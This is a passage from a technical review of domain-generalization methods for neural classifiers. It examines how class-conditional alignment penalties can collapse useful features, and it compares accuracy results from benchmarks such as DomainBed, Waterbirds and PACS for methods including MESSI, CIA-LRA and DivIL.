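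Label information also does not fall when an embedding loses distinctions within a class. With two equally common classes, it is at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats. An embedding that collapses each class to its own point reaches this maximum, and so does one that also separates gulls from pelicans. The theorem concerns information that the trained task needs, which does not include such within-class distinctions.

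The proof also assumes that *I*(*Z*; *Y*) is the same for the smaller and the larger set of environments, but in practice new environments change the data. Suppose the first two environments are lakes where 95% of the birds are waterbirds. The label has an entropy of 0.20 nats, so a perfect encoder has 0.20 nats of label information. Adding two forests of the same size, where 95% of the birds are landbirds, makes the classes equally common overall. The same encoder is still exactly invariant, but its label information rises to 0.69 nats. The theorem holds only if the joint distribution of images and labels stays fixed as environments are added.

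Because the objective sums over pairs of environments, the total penalty can also grow with the number of environments. At a fixed λ, going from three environments (3 pairs) to seventeen (136 pairs) can increase it about 45-fold. An observed loss might come from this larger effective weight, which averaging over pairs would avoid.

Nguyen, Tran and colleagues construct an example with two features to show that invariance across all environments can discard useful information. In two of the four environments, the first feature equals the label (+1 or −1) and the second is noise. In the other two, the second feature equals the label and the first is noise. They argue that a single invariant embedding must give up at least one feature.

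This does not follow. Suppose the noise is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The sum of the features then has the same distribution in all four environments for each label: 2 or 0 when the label is +1, and −2 or 0 when the label is −1. A classifier that uses the sum is right 75% of the time, and no classifier that sees only the two features can do better when the environments are equally common. A router would have the same limit, because the features do not show which of them is informative. If the noise were distinguishable from the label, an encoder could identify the informative feature and output it alone, making the representation both invariant and perfectly predictive.

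Nguyen, Tran and colleagues also varied the number of environments, using versions of MNIST that differ in digit rotation and in how strongly colour predicts the label. They kept the total number of training images fixed. In the test environment, the digits are upright and colour is unrelated to the label. As in Colored MNIST, the expected accuracy of a classifier that uses shape is at most 75%. The table gives test accuracy for MESSI and for Deep CORAL with three penalty weights γ.

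| Method | 3 environments | 7 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep CORAL, γ = 1 | 50.84 | 68.45 | 71.96 | 70.44 | 69.38 |
| Deep CORAL, γ = 100 | 50.79 | 68.85 | 70.10 | 69.10 | 66.46 |
| Deep CORAL, γ = 500 | 50.79 | 59.95 | 64.89 | 67.69 | 59.78 |
| MESSI | 50.79 | 74.00 | 75.31 | 74.80 | 73.45 |

Every method became more accurate as the number of environments increased to nine, as expected when the environments show that colour is unreliable. With more environments, accuracy eventually declined, especially under a stronger penalty. Deep CORAL's accuracy at seventeen environments was 2.6 points below its best result at γ = 1 and 7.9 points below it at γ = 500.

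The difference between those two declines is evidence that strong alignment does more harm when environments are numerous and varied. The decline at γ = 1 is harder to interpret because the comparison has no ERM results, and adding rotations while keeping the number of images fixed may itself make the task harder. Deep CORAL is related to same-class alignment but ignores class labels, so the experiment doesn't show how a purely class-conditional penalty would behave as environments are added.

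## What alignment does to accuracy on benchmarks

In the λ sweeps, a strong penalty destroyed features that the classifier needed. Benchmark papers usually report accuracy without measuring features, and accuracy can fall for reasons other than collapse.

### Three reasons for lower accuracy

The most harmless reason for a drop in accuracy is that the model has stopped using a cue that helped on data like the training set. In the two-feature model with a rare reversal, the ERM classifier is right on 95% of examples from the training mix, and a classifier that uses only the stable feature is right on 84%. Removing the cue therefore lowers accuracy by 11 points even though the stable feature is intact. A balanced test set, where the cue reverses in half the examples, reveals this because ERM scores only 53% there, while the stable classifier still scores 84%.

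A drop in accuracy that remains on balanced data may come from collapse of the learned representation. To test this, researchers can freeze the aligned encoder and an ERM encoder, then train a new head on each with balanced data. If the aligned encoder still does worse, it has probably lost useful features. If the new head closes the gap, the old head caused the drop.

ERM encoders are a strong baseline once their last layer is retrained. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) lists worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds as 70.8% for ERM and 92.3% for DFR, which retrains only the last layer on balanced validation data. The ERM embedding already contained the information needed to classify the bird, but the original last layer used too little of it.

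The penalty can also hinder optimisation, so that training fails to reach a good solution even though one exists. Plotting the final classification loss on the training data against λ helps test this. A flat curve is evidence against this explanation, but a rising curve doesn't confirm it, because collapse or discarding a useful cue can also raise the loss.

Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, show how this happens with IRM, which constrains losses instead of aligning examples. For an example with label 1 and logit φ, they find that the IRM penalty multiplies the ordinary gradient by

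$$\alpha(\varphi)=1+2\lambda\varphi\big[\sigma(\varphi)+\varphi\,\sigma(\varphi)(1-\sigma(\varphi))-1\big],$$

where σ is the logistic function. At λ = 100, this factor is negative whenever the network gives the correct class a probability between about 50.3% and 78%. A training step then makes a correct prediction less confident. The formula treats each example alone, whereas the real penalty squares an average over the environment, so examples can partly offset one another.

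Qiao and Low also trained networks for 20,000 steps on Colored MNIST with 25% label noise. Under strong IRM or V-REx penalties, the networks did not memorise most of the wrong labels, although memorising all of them would have brought both the loss and the penalty to zero. Failing to reach that minimum was useful here because it kept the networks from fitting most of the label noise.

A KL penalty on pairs can also outweigh the classification loss. The lake gull is the better predicted of the two gulls. The classification loss raises its waterbird logit with a gradient of 0.1, while the KL penalty lowers it with a gradient of 0.16λ. If both terms weight the example equally, its prediction gets worse at any λ above 0.62.

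Vuong and colleagues state two conditions that any classifier must meet to generalise: it must be optimal in every training environment, and its encoder must keep all the information in the input about the stable factor. They argue that existing methods, including alignment, can inadvertently violate these conditions. Their causal model does not cover cues that depend on the label, such as colour in Colored MNIST. In that dataset, the best classifier for each training environment uses colour, so removing colour makes the classifier suboptimal in training.

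### A loss of accuracy with every stable feature intact

*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows that removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy even when the representation does not collapse and the feature adds no information. The theory covers linear models with more features than training examples, where many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. It assumes that training picks the set with the smallest squared norm.

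Suppose the label is $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2$ and the cue is $s = z_1 + \alpha z_2$, so the stable features determine both. The only training example has $z = (1, 0)$, $s = 1$ and $y = 2$. Without the cue, the smallest weights that fit are $(2, 0)$, with a squared norm of 4, and the model does not use $z_2$. With the cue, a weight of 1 on $z_1$ and 1 on $s$ also fits, with a squared norm of 2. This second model predicts $z_1 + s = 2z_1 + \alpha z_2$. If $\alpha = 2$, its predictions are right on every input and removing the cue makes them worse, but if $\alpha = -2$, removing the cue makes them better.

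Balancing the data does not settle which case applies. With *Z* for the stable features of the training examples, *S* for their cues and *Y* for their labels, the weight on the cue is

$$w=\frac{S^{\top}(ZZ^{\top})^{-1}Y}{1+S^{\top}(ZZ^{\top})^{-1}S}.$$

A cue can get nonzero weight even when it is uncorrelated with the label. For example, a dataset might have four examples, one for each combination of label ±1 and cue ±1, with stable feature vectors at right angles to each other. If these vectors have length 1 where the cue and label agree and length 2 where they disagree, the cue's weight is *w* = 1.5/3.5 = 0.43. Khani and Liang prove that for almost any cues and labels, including balanced ones, removing the cue raises the test error for some stable features and lowers it for others.

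When the retraining set is small, a new head can do badly even if the embedding has lost no information, because the examples don't cover some directions in the embedding. Low accuracy with a retrained head therefore doesn't prove that alignment removed information.

In their experiments on images and text, they removed the cue from the input instead of aligning examples. In one experiment, a network was trained on 1,000 labelled CelebA photographs to predict whether the person wore lipstick. The cue was a separate input recording whether the person wore earrings.

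| | All | Neither | Earrings only | Lipstick only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of examples | 100 | 52.0 | 3.4 | 28.8 | 15.8 |
| With the cue | 83.5 | 85.4 | 33.3 | 79.6 | 95.0 |
| Without the cue | 82.5 | 82.0 | 59.1 | 85.2 | 84.1 |
| Without the cue, after self-training | 83.2 | 83.4 | 58.7 | 84.8 | 85.2 |

Average accuracy fell by one point, while accuracy on the four groups changed by between −10.9 and +25.8 points. If the groups counted equally, accuracy would have risen from 73.3% to 77.6%. The measured loss therefore looks harmless, the result of dropping a cue that helped on the usual mix of groups. The same holds for the test with pairs of digits, where accuracy fell from 92.7% to 92.1% but would have risen from 75% to 79% with equal weights. A loss on balanced data is possible in theory, but neither experiment shows one.

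In the digit experiment, the accuracy gap between the models with and without the cue shrank as the training set grew. On CelebA, the model with the cue labelled a large set of unlabelled images, and a model without the cue then learned from those labels. This self-training recovered most of the lost accuracy without more labelled data.

Khani and Liang also found that removing one cue can increase reliance on another. The CelebA network's accuracy on people with earrings but no lipstick was 37.0% with hair colour as a second cue and 33.3% without it.

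### DomainBed

Before DomainBed, papers often compared their methods with weak versions of ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained ERM with a ResNet-50, strong augmentation and careful tuning, and it beat the best earlier results they found on all four datasets they checked, including PACS (85.7% vs. 84.5%). Because other methods might also improve under the same conditions, they reran eight of them.

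The table gives accuracy in unseen environments, averaged over the seven datasets. CORAL and MMD match feature distributions without regard to class. C-DANN, the class-conditional version of domain-adversarial training, is the only one of these methods that compares environments within a class.

| Data used to choose settings | ERM | CORAL | MMD | C-DANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from training environments | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.8 | 66.1 |
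| One training environment at a time | 63.8 | 63.9 | 64.7 | 61.1 |
| Images from the test environment | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.4 | 68.7 |

None of the eight methods beat ERM by more than one point under any selection rule. Matching distributions did not lower accuracy in general, since CORAL was level with ERM throughout. MMD leads ERM under the second and third rules only because of Colored MNIST, and without that dataset it would trail by about 0.3 points under both.

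C-DANN reduces accuracy more clearly. With settings chosen on the training environments, it scored below ERM by 2.9 points on PACS, 1.9 on OfficeHome and 2.3 on DomainNet, a large collection of images in six styles, but above ERM by 0.8 on VLCS. Choosing settings on the test environment closes most of the average gap, again because of Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, C-DANN averaged about one point below ERM with either way of choosing settings.

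Collapse could explain that point, but so could an adversarial loss that is hard to optimise. C-DANN also has more settings to tune than ERM, and each method had only 20 random trials per test environment. The DomainBed comparison measured only accuracy, so it cannot separate these possible causes.

### Current pretrained networks

Later papers often reprint DomainBed's figures. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) lists 85.5% for ERM and 86.2% for CORAL on PACS, values that go back to a later version of the DomainBed paper. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reran both methods with a ResNet-50, and ERM came out ahead, with 84.1% to CORAL's 82.9%. On VLCS, CORAL still led, with 75.6% to ERM's 74.5%. Differences of about a point between ERM and CORAL evidently depend on who runs the experiment.

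Contrastive alignment has done better as one part of a larger method. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started from SWAD, which averages a network's weights over training and scored 70.6% on OfficeHome. Adding a contrastive loss that paired each image only with altered copies of itself lowered accuracy to 68.9%. Adding same-class positives from other environments, together with stronger augmentation, raised it to 71.8%.

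The full method, which also keeps the network close to its pretrained features, reached 73.5%. Without the cross-environment contrastive part, it reached 73.1%, so alignment added only 0.4 points when the pretrained features were already being preserved.

Larger pretrained networks leave even less room for improvement. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) trained linear heads by ERM on PACS and obtained 98.59% with a large CLIP model and 96.08% with a large DINOv2 model, which learned from images without captions. The advantage of the paper's own method, which gives the classifier information about the environment, shrank as the networks grew. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) reports a similar pattern for other methods, whose advantage over a linear head often fell to almost nothing or became negative on strong networks. Its examples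 are methods that distil or preserve pretrained features, not alignment penalties.

Fine-tuning a pretrained network can lower accuracy far more than choosing alignment over ERM does. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) tested OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, on images in the four PACS styles. The model scored 97.0% without fine-tuning, 85.2% after fine-tuning with ERM, and 83.2% with CORAL, an alignment method. With MIRO, which penalises departures from the pretrained features, it scored 96.4%.

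*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) argues that forcing CLIP's features to be the same in every environment could make the network lose useful ones. The OpenCLIP result is consistent with this concern but does not confirm it, because the comparison did not test the features directly. The paper also warns that large pretrained models may already have been trained on data like the test images, which makes high PACS scores hard to interpret.

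By 2025, research on CLIP had largely moved away from explicit alignment. *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025), a survey, describes a shift towards using the link between images and text, and calls PACS and VLCS nearly saturated. *Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* (2025) still includes MMD as a baseline, but MMD scores 74.6%, below both IRM (75.8%) and the paper's own method.

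These comparisons mostly concern alignment that ignores class labels. The closest evidence on same-class alignment comes from Bai, Ji and colleagues, who tested MatchDG on frozen CLIP embeddings. The choice of pairs still determined whether MatchDG beat ERM on PACS or fell far below it.

### Waterbirds without a cost in average accuracy

Yadav and colleagues report 92.5% worst-group and 95.4% average accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 70.8% and 91.6% for ERM. Their method finds the bird in each training image, cuts it out and uses an image generator to fill in four new backgrounds, two with water and two with land. A contrastive loss then pulls together counterfactual positive pairs, which show the same bird on different backgrounds.

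The extra images increase the training set from 4,756 images to 23,780. Judging by the backgrounds requested in the prompts, the number of waterbirds on land rises from 56 to about 2,200, or 41% of all waterbirds, so the background is already a much weaker cue before any alignment. The prompts also target this known cue directly.

After the contrastive stage, Yadav and colleagues discard the projection head and fine-tune the network for six passes through the data. The first two give all groups equal weight, and the rest use group DRO, which needs group labels. They also use lower learning rates in the encoder to protect what it learned. Removing one part at a time gave these results:

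| Version | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 92.5 | 95.4 |
| Without the contrastive stage | 89.6 | 93.9 |
| Without the equal-weight passes | 87.7 | 93.3 |
| Without lower learning rates in the encoder | 85.8 | 92.2 |

Contrastive alignment added 2.9 points to worst-group accuracy and 1.5 to average accuracy. This is good evidence that alignment need not reduce accuracy when the pairs are right, although the contrastive stage also gave the network ten more training passes. DaC, which recombines parts of existing images and has no such contrastive stage, reached comparable accuracy in the same comparison, with 92.4% for the worst group and 95.3% on average.

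The 95.4% average is probably not comparable with the one for Correct-N-Contrast. Zhang and colleagues' ERM average matches Sagawa and colleagues' 97.3%, which is weighted to match the mix of groups in the training set. Yadav and colleagues do not specify their weighting, but their ERM average of 91.6% suggests that they used the balanced test set without reweighting. Ignoring the background does not lower average accuracy on such a test set. The 95.4% is therefore evidence against collapse, but it does not show that the method matches ERM on data like the training set.

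### Choosing λ without target data

All these comparisons depend on how the experimenters set λ. In the two-feature model with a rare reversal, validation on the training mix favours λ = 0 and makes an effective penalty look harmful, because the cue helps there. Choosing λ this way can therefore make alignment seem safe but useless, by selecting a λ too small to have any effect.

Choosing λ by holding out one training environment at a time better matches the goal of generalizing to unseen environments, but an alignment penalty then requires at least three training environments. Colored MNIST has only two in DomainBed, so holding one out leaves a single environment and nothing to align it with. MMD's 42.6% accuracy on that dataset under this rule, compared with 34.2% for ERM, therefore cannot come from an informed choice of λ.

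*When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (Zaveri, 2026) combined the two rules by keeping the 16 settings with the best pooled validation scores, then picking the one with the highest held-out average minus its standard deviation. Over 14 target environments, balanced accuracy was 0.097 points higher than with pooled validation alone (95% interval −0.685 to +0.960). It was higher in five environments and lower in nine. Zaveri notes that this result does not prove the rules equivalent, but it gives no reason to expect a reliable gain.

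Choosing λ with data from the test environment avoids the problem, but the resulting accuracy measures how well the method could do if someone already knew the right λ. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that researchers label such results clearly and limit how often they consult the test environment. They also argue that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

Studies of worst-group accuracy usually rely on a validation set with group labels. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) acknowledges that every method it compares, including those that train without group information, uses that information to select the final model. The labels also have to be accurate. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), validation scores predicted test scores only weakly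 on the Follicles dataset, even with the true labels. With automatically inferred labels, choosing a model by its validation score was little better than choosing at random.

ERM benefits from group labels too. When Qiao and Low weighted the four Waterbirds groups equally and chose settings by worst-group accuracy, ERM reached 86.7%, compared with 60.0% in Sagawa and colleagues' experiment. IRM reached 87.0% and V-REx 87.4%, but their differences from ERM were within the noise. If only the alignment method uses group labels, much of its apparent gain may come from balancing and tuning.

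## Methods that align without losing features

Pairwise alignment damages features because it penalises every difference between two examples of a class. Methods can reduce this damage by comparing fewer examples, comparing them less strictly, adding a loss term that keeps their representations apart, or leaving the encoder unchanged and correcting only the classifier head.

The simplest change is to compare class means instead of individual examples, so that the loss doesn't penalize variation within a class. MASF's KL loss works similarly. But environments can have equal class means and still be easy to tell apart, so many methods still compare individual examples and limit the damage to learned features in other ways.

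### Fewer pairs: CIA-LRA

Wang and colleagues developed a variant of CIA for graphs without environment labels, called CIA-LRA (localized reweighting alignment). It aligns two nodes *i* and *j* of class *c* only if the shortest path between them, *d*(*i*, *j*), has at most *t* links. It also weights each pair by the labels of the surrounding nodes. Let $r_i^k$ be the share of node *i*'s neighbours that belong to class *k*, counting all nodes within reach of the network's layers. The weight is

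$$w_{ij}=\mathrm{Norm}\left(\frac{\sum_{k\neq c}|r_i^k-r_j^k|}{d(i,j)\,|r_i^c-r_j^c|}\right),$$

where Norm rescales the weights to run from 0 to 1. Training minimises the classification loss plus λ times the weighted distance between the paired embeddings.

The rule assumes that neighbours of other classes mix unrelated features into a node's embedding, so a large difference in those neighbours suggests that the spurious parts differ. It also treats similar shares of same-class neighbours as a sign that the stable parts are alike. For example, one machine-learning paper in a citation graph might have 60% machine-learning neighbours, 30% statistics and 10% biology, while another, two links away, has 50%, 5% and 45%. The fraction for this pair is 0.6/(2 × 0.1) = 3. If the second paper instead had 20%, 60% and 20%, the fraction would be 0.4/(2 × 0.4) = 0.5, and CIA-LRA would align the pair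 much more weakly.

With two classes, the weight in this rule depends only on the distance *d*. The shares of same-class and other-class neighbours add up to one, so any difference in one equals the difference in the other, and the two cancel.

CIA-LRA also trains a second network that gives each link a strength between 0 and 1. The encoder uses these strengths as a mask when it combines information from neighbouring nodes. The mask is meant to isolate the part of the neighbourhood that determines the label.

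The table compares CIA-LRA with CIA, which had the true environment labels. Each figure is average accuracy in unseen environments over six dataset splits. The published average for CIA in the last row is 61.83, but its six individual results average 62.03.

| Network and shift | CIA | CIA-LRA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAT, covariate | 59.68 | 61.94 | 2.26 |
| GAT, concept | 60.89 | 63.03 | 2.14 |
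| GCN, covariate | 58.38 | 59.79 | 1.41 |
| GCN, concept | 62.03 | 65.31 | 3.28 |

CIA-LRA beat CIA in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The largest gain was on CBAS, from 85.71% to 94.53%. On Arxiv, the largest dataset, the gains never exceeded 0.82 points.

Better pairs explain only part of this improvement. CIA averages 62.38% accuracy on the four splits of Cora with the GAT, and CIA-LRA averages 65.42%. CIA-LRA scores 63.39% without the mask, so choosing and weighting the pairs adds about one point over CIA, and the mask adds another two. Accuracy falls to 63.22% without the numerator of the weight, 63.64% without the distance, and 63.91% without the same-class term. Moving the same-class term into the numerator, which favours pairs whose stable features probably differ, gives 62.70%.

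The best range for *t* is uncertain. Wang and colleagues recommend about 2 to 6 links and searched that range in their main experiments. In a separate test at λ = 0.05, accuracy was highest between 6 and 10 links and clearly lower at 2, where few pairs remain. Extending the range further brought little benefit and lowered accuracy on CBAS under covariate shift.

The four-class synthetic task provides some direct evidence about collapse. At λ = 0.5, where CIA collapsed, CIA-LRA kept higher accuracy and more within-class variance in its stable features. But CIA-LRA's weights never exceed 1 and are often much smaller, so the same λ gives it a weaker total penalty. In the main comparison on this task, its lead was smaller, with 39.1% accuracy against CIA's 37.0%. Wang and colleagues report in an appendix that both methods lose accuracy at λ = 0.5 on Cora and CBAS, CIA earlier and more severely,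 but in the main text they describe CIA-LRA's accuracy on Cora as rising up to that value.

They also derive a bound on test error that grows with the difference between the other-class neighbours of training nodes and those of test nodes. The bound assumes a fixed encoder that averages each node's neighbours, so training cannot change this difference. The claim that CIA-LRA reduces it therefore rests on an informal argument.

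### Fewer environments per constraint: MESSI

If a feature is stable in photographs and paintings but absent from sketches, aligning all three styles discourages the network from using it. MESSI, a mixture-of-experts method by Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, gives each expert its own alignment penalty, with more weight on the environments that expert handles, so different experts can keep different features.

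This only works if the experts specialise, so MESSI adds three more terms to the classification and alignment losses. Let $\pi_m(x)$ be the share of image *x* that the router sends to expert *m* out of *M*, and let $\tilde H_m$ be the matrix of that expert's outputs on a batch of *B* images, rescaled to unit norm. The terms are

$$L_{\text{sp}}=-\mathbb{E}_x\sum_m\pi_m(x)\ln\pi_m(x),\qquad L_{\text{bal}}=\sum_m\Big(\mathbb{E}_x[\pi_m(x)]-\tfrac1M\Big)^2,\qquad L_{\text{div}}=\sum_{m\neq n}\Big\|\tfrac1B\tilde H_m^{\top}\tilde H_n\Big\|_F^2.$$

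$L_{\text{sp}}$ encourages the router to send each image to few experts, $L_{\text{bal}}$ keeps all experts in use, and $L_{\text{div}}$ penalises experts that produce similar features.

Nguyen, Tran and colleagues compared versions of the method with the same architecture on PACS. The table combines two of their ablations.

| Version | Accuracy on PACS |
|---|---|
| Experts without alignment | 89.1 |
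| Alignment across all environments | 87.1 |
| Alignment of a random subset of environment pairs | 87.0 |
| Alignment weighted by environment, ignoring class | 88.2 |
| MESSI without $L_{\text{sp}}$ and $L_{\text{bal}}$ | 89.0 |
| MESSI without its alignment loss | 86.9 |
| MESSI without $L_{\text{sp}}$ | 87.1 |
| MESSI without $L_{\text{bal}}$ | 88.8 |
| MESSI without $L_{\text{div}}$ | 88.8 |
| MESSI | 90.9 |

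Global alignment lowered accuracy by 2.0 points, while MESSI raised it by 1.8. The choice of environments seems to matter. Global alignment gives every pair full weight, so a stronger total penalty might explain its result, but random selection did no better.

The gain is fragile, though. With any part removed, the method scored no higher than experts trained without alignment. Selective alignment without the two routing terms avoided the loss but brought no gain, and the routing terms without alignment made results worse. Only the full method beat the plain classifier, and its standard deviation was 0.7 points.

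With a small vision transformer, MESSI averaged 66.2% on four DomainBed datasets, compared with 61.9% for ERM and 64.2% for GMoE, an earlier mixture-of-experts method. Replacing the optimal transport distance with MMD lowered the average to 64.3%. With a ResNet-50, the optimal transport version took about twelve times as long to train as ERM, and the MMD version about four times as long.

On iWildCam, which has 243 training camera locations, MESSI scored a macro F1 of 33.2 at unseen locations, compared with 26.7 for GMoE. Each training step aligned images from only four locations, so the method can run with many environments. But the comparison did not include global alignment, the approach MESSI is meant to improve on.

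Nguyen, Tran and colleagues also measured the effective rank of the experts' combined outputs on OfficeHome, which was 4.21 for MESSI, 3.75 without $L_{\text{div}}$ and 3.64 for GMoE. The higher rank shows that the experts differ from one another, which $L_{\text{div}}$ directly rewards, but not that any expert keeps the differences between gulls and pelicans. MESSI's transport penalty still favours a single point per class within each expert.

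### Keeping examples of a class apart

A different approach keeps every pair but adds a loss that pushes examples of the same class apart. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Balanced*, combine a supervised contrastive loss with a class-conditional self-supervised loss:

$$L=(1-\alpha)L_{\text{sup}}+\alpha L_{\text{cNCE}},\qquad L_{\text{cNCE}}(x)=-\ln\frac{\exp\big(f(x)^{\top}f(a(x))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{x^+}\exp\big(f(x)^{\top}f(x^+)/\tau\big)}.$$

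Here *f* is the encoder, *a*(*x*) is an altered copy of the image *x*, and $x^+$ ranges over the other images in its class. The second loss pulls a gull photograph towards its own altered copy and pushes it away from all other waterbirds. Unlike the self-supervised term that Lee, Oh and colleagues analysed, it does not use images of other classes as negatives.

For two classes, Chen, Fu and colleagues analyse a simple arrangement that splits each class into two points, at an angle θ on either side of its collapsed position. Collapse stops being the best choice within this family when α exceeds 2/3, and the best angle is then

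$$\theta=\arcsin\sqrt{\frac{\tau}{2}\ln\frac{3\alpha-1}{3-3\alpha}}.$$

The result covers only a limited range of α. For τ = 0.1 and 128 dimensions, the upper end of the range is about 0.68, and the best angle in the middle of the range is only 3 degrees. Above the upper end, spreading both classes over the whole sphere gives a lower loss than the split arrangement but mixes the classes. On CIFAR-10, Chen, Fu and colleagues observed the same sequence of collapse, a small region of spread, and then uniformity as α grew.

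Besides spread, a useful embedding needs something to keep similar images together. If the encoder can place each image anywhere, swapping the positions of a gull and a pelican leaves the loss unchanged, even though it makes the two species harder to separate. Altered copies of the images help if the encoder treats similar copies alike. Chen, Fu and colleagues also train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a vector and reconstructs the image from it, together with a loss for predicting the class. They append this vector to the contrastive embedding.

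They trained the networks on coarse classes, such as animals and vehicles, then froze the networks and trained a linear probe on finer classes, such as cat and dog. The table gives the probe's accuracy.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised contrastive loss only | 77.6 | 60.5 | 44.9 |
| Supervised contrastive loss | 51.8 | 56.1 | 43.9 |
| With the class-conditional loss | 77.1 | 58.7 | 45.8 |
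| With the autoencoder | 71.7 | 63.8 | 49.3 |
| With both | 79.1 | 65.0 | 49.6 |

Across five datasets, the class-conditional loss added 7.3 points on average, and the full method added 11.1. The loss helped most on CIFAR-10, which has only two coarse classes, so training on them can discard the most fine detail. On CIFAR-100, the network trained with this loss still scored below one trained without labels. The autoencoder did better there, but it adds information from a separate network and does not prevent the contrastive embedding from losing that information.

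Chen, Fu and colleagues also divided the spread of each finer class by the spread of the coarse class around it. A low ratio means the finer classes form tight, separate clusters. The highest ratio fell from 1.94 for the supervised contrastive loss to 1.05 with the added loss and 1.03 with the autoencoder. Together with the probes, this is good evidence that the remedy reduces collapse and doesn't only raise accuracy on the trained task.

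The evidence on spurious features is less direct, because group DRO, not alignment, trained the final classifier. The researchers clustered the embeddings and used the clusters as groups for group DRO. Replacing clusters from the supervised contrastive loss with clusters from their method raised worst-group accuracy from 86.8% to 88.6% on Waterbirds and from 66.1% to 89.4% on CelebA. On a skin-lesion dataset, the corresponding measure fell from 93.3 to 92.6. These results show that a richer embedding can help to find groups.

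Adding this loss to cross-environment alignment could also bring back the background cue, because one way to push a gull on a lake away from a gull in a forest is to encode the background more strongly. Drawing the same-class negatives from the anchor's own environment would avoid this, since a gull and a pelican on the same lake differ in species but not in background. Chen, Fu and colleagues did not test this, because their method compares images by class without using environments.

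### Over-invariance and DivIL

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DivIL*, use the term "over-invariance" for a model that drops part of the stable information because the rest is enough in training. If $Z_c$ contains the stable features, a subset *O* is over-invariant when

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[Y\mid O]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[Y\mid Z_c]\qquad\text{but}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[Y\mid O]\neq\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[Y\mid Z_c].$$

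An embedding that keeps a waterbird's feet and discards its bill is over-invariant if the feet are sometimes hidden in new images.

The definition is narrow because it requires the stable features to predict the training labels as accurately as all features combined. In Colored MNIST, colour adds information about the noisy training labels, so the digit's shape does not count as an invariant feature. The definition suits data with redundant stable features better than data where a spurious cue helps predict the training labels.

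Their method, DivIL, adds a self-supervised contrastive loss to any existing invariance penalty:

$$L=L_{\text{pred}}+\lambda L_{\text{inv}}+\beta L_{\text{self}}.$$

$L_{\text{self}}$ compares each example with an altered copy of itself and uses other examples as negatives. DivIL sets a fixed share of the embedding's dimensions to zero before computing this loss, which Wang, Zhou and colleagues intend to further protect diversity. The published formula for $L_{\text{self}}$ lacks a minus sign before the distances. The omission is probably a misprint, because the formula as printed would push an example away from its own copy.

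A test on natural language inference comes closest to same-class alignment, because its invariance penalty is a supervised contrastive loss modelled on Correct-N-Contrast. The task is to classify whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Wang, Zhou and colleagues trained the older language model GPT-2 on sentence pairs from SNLI and tested it on two parts of MNLI, which covers other kinds of text.

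| Added losses | SNLI | MNLI, matched | MNLI, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 77.7 | 54.4 | 54.7 |
| Supervised contrastive | 77.6 | 54.5 | 56.6 |
| Self-supervised contrastive | 78.8 | 54.5 | 57.1 |
| Both (DivIL) | 79.3 | 55.5 | 59.2 |

Adding the self-supervised loss to the supervised one raised accuracy by 1.0 and 2.6 points on the two new test sets. These figures are for the best combination of loss weights in a grid search and include no measure of variation between runs.

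DivIL's gains with other penalties are mixed. On Colored MNIST, it raised test accuracy from 65.30% to 66.40% with IRM, from 67.05% to 67.50% with V-REx, and from 69.18% to 69.25% with Fishr, which matches gradients across environments. Each gain is about the size of the variation between runs, or smaller. On eight graph datasets, adding DivIL to the CIGA method improved every score, by 1.5 points on average, but about 40% of the total gain came from one dataset with a standard deviation of 11.2 points.

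Wang, Zhou and colleagues fed networks synthetic inputs with all features set to zero except those being tested, and measured the length of the resulting embedding, which they call the strength of those features. IRM and V-REx gave some stable features much less strength than others, and the self-supervised loss increased the strength of all of them. But multiplying an embedding by ten also multiplies every strength by ten without adding information, so a probe for each feature would be a better test. The experiment did not include same-class alignment.

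### Looser comparisons and protected features

Gao and colleagues' logit attribution matching keeps the pairs but weights each feature's difference by its influence on the labelled class. In *Generalization Beyond Feature Alignment*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2022) argue that requiring two embeddings to match neuron by neuron reduces the diversity of features. Their looser method, concept contrast, compares the higher-level concepts that the neurons encode. Two photographs of a dog could then match on the concept "dog" while differing in neurons that describe its pose. As with class means, the benefit depends on which differences the method ignores, since these may include differences in background.

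Another way to avoid losing features is to keep the network close to its pretrained features. Wei and colleagues' domain-connecting contrastive learning does this while aligning same-class images from different environments. On OfficeHome, most of the method's gain came from protecting the pretrained features, and alignment added little.

### Starting from richer features

Alignment cannot preserve a feature that the encoder never learned. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, therefore train in several rounds. Each round emphasises examples that the features from earlier rounds handle poorly, which forces the network to learn new features. A single network then learns to reproduce the results of all rounds, and training with the invariance penalty starts from that network.

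Feature-augmented training, from *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023), likewise alternates between learning new features and retaining old ones. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2025) aims for a classifier that uses several stable features, so that it still works when one is missing. In the waterbird example, both the bill and the feet should contribute to the prediction.

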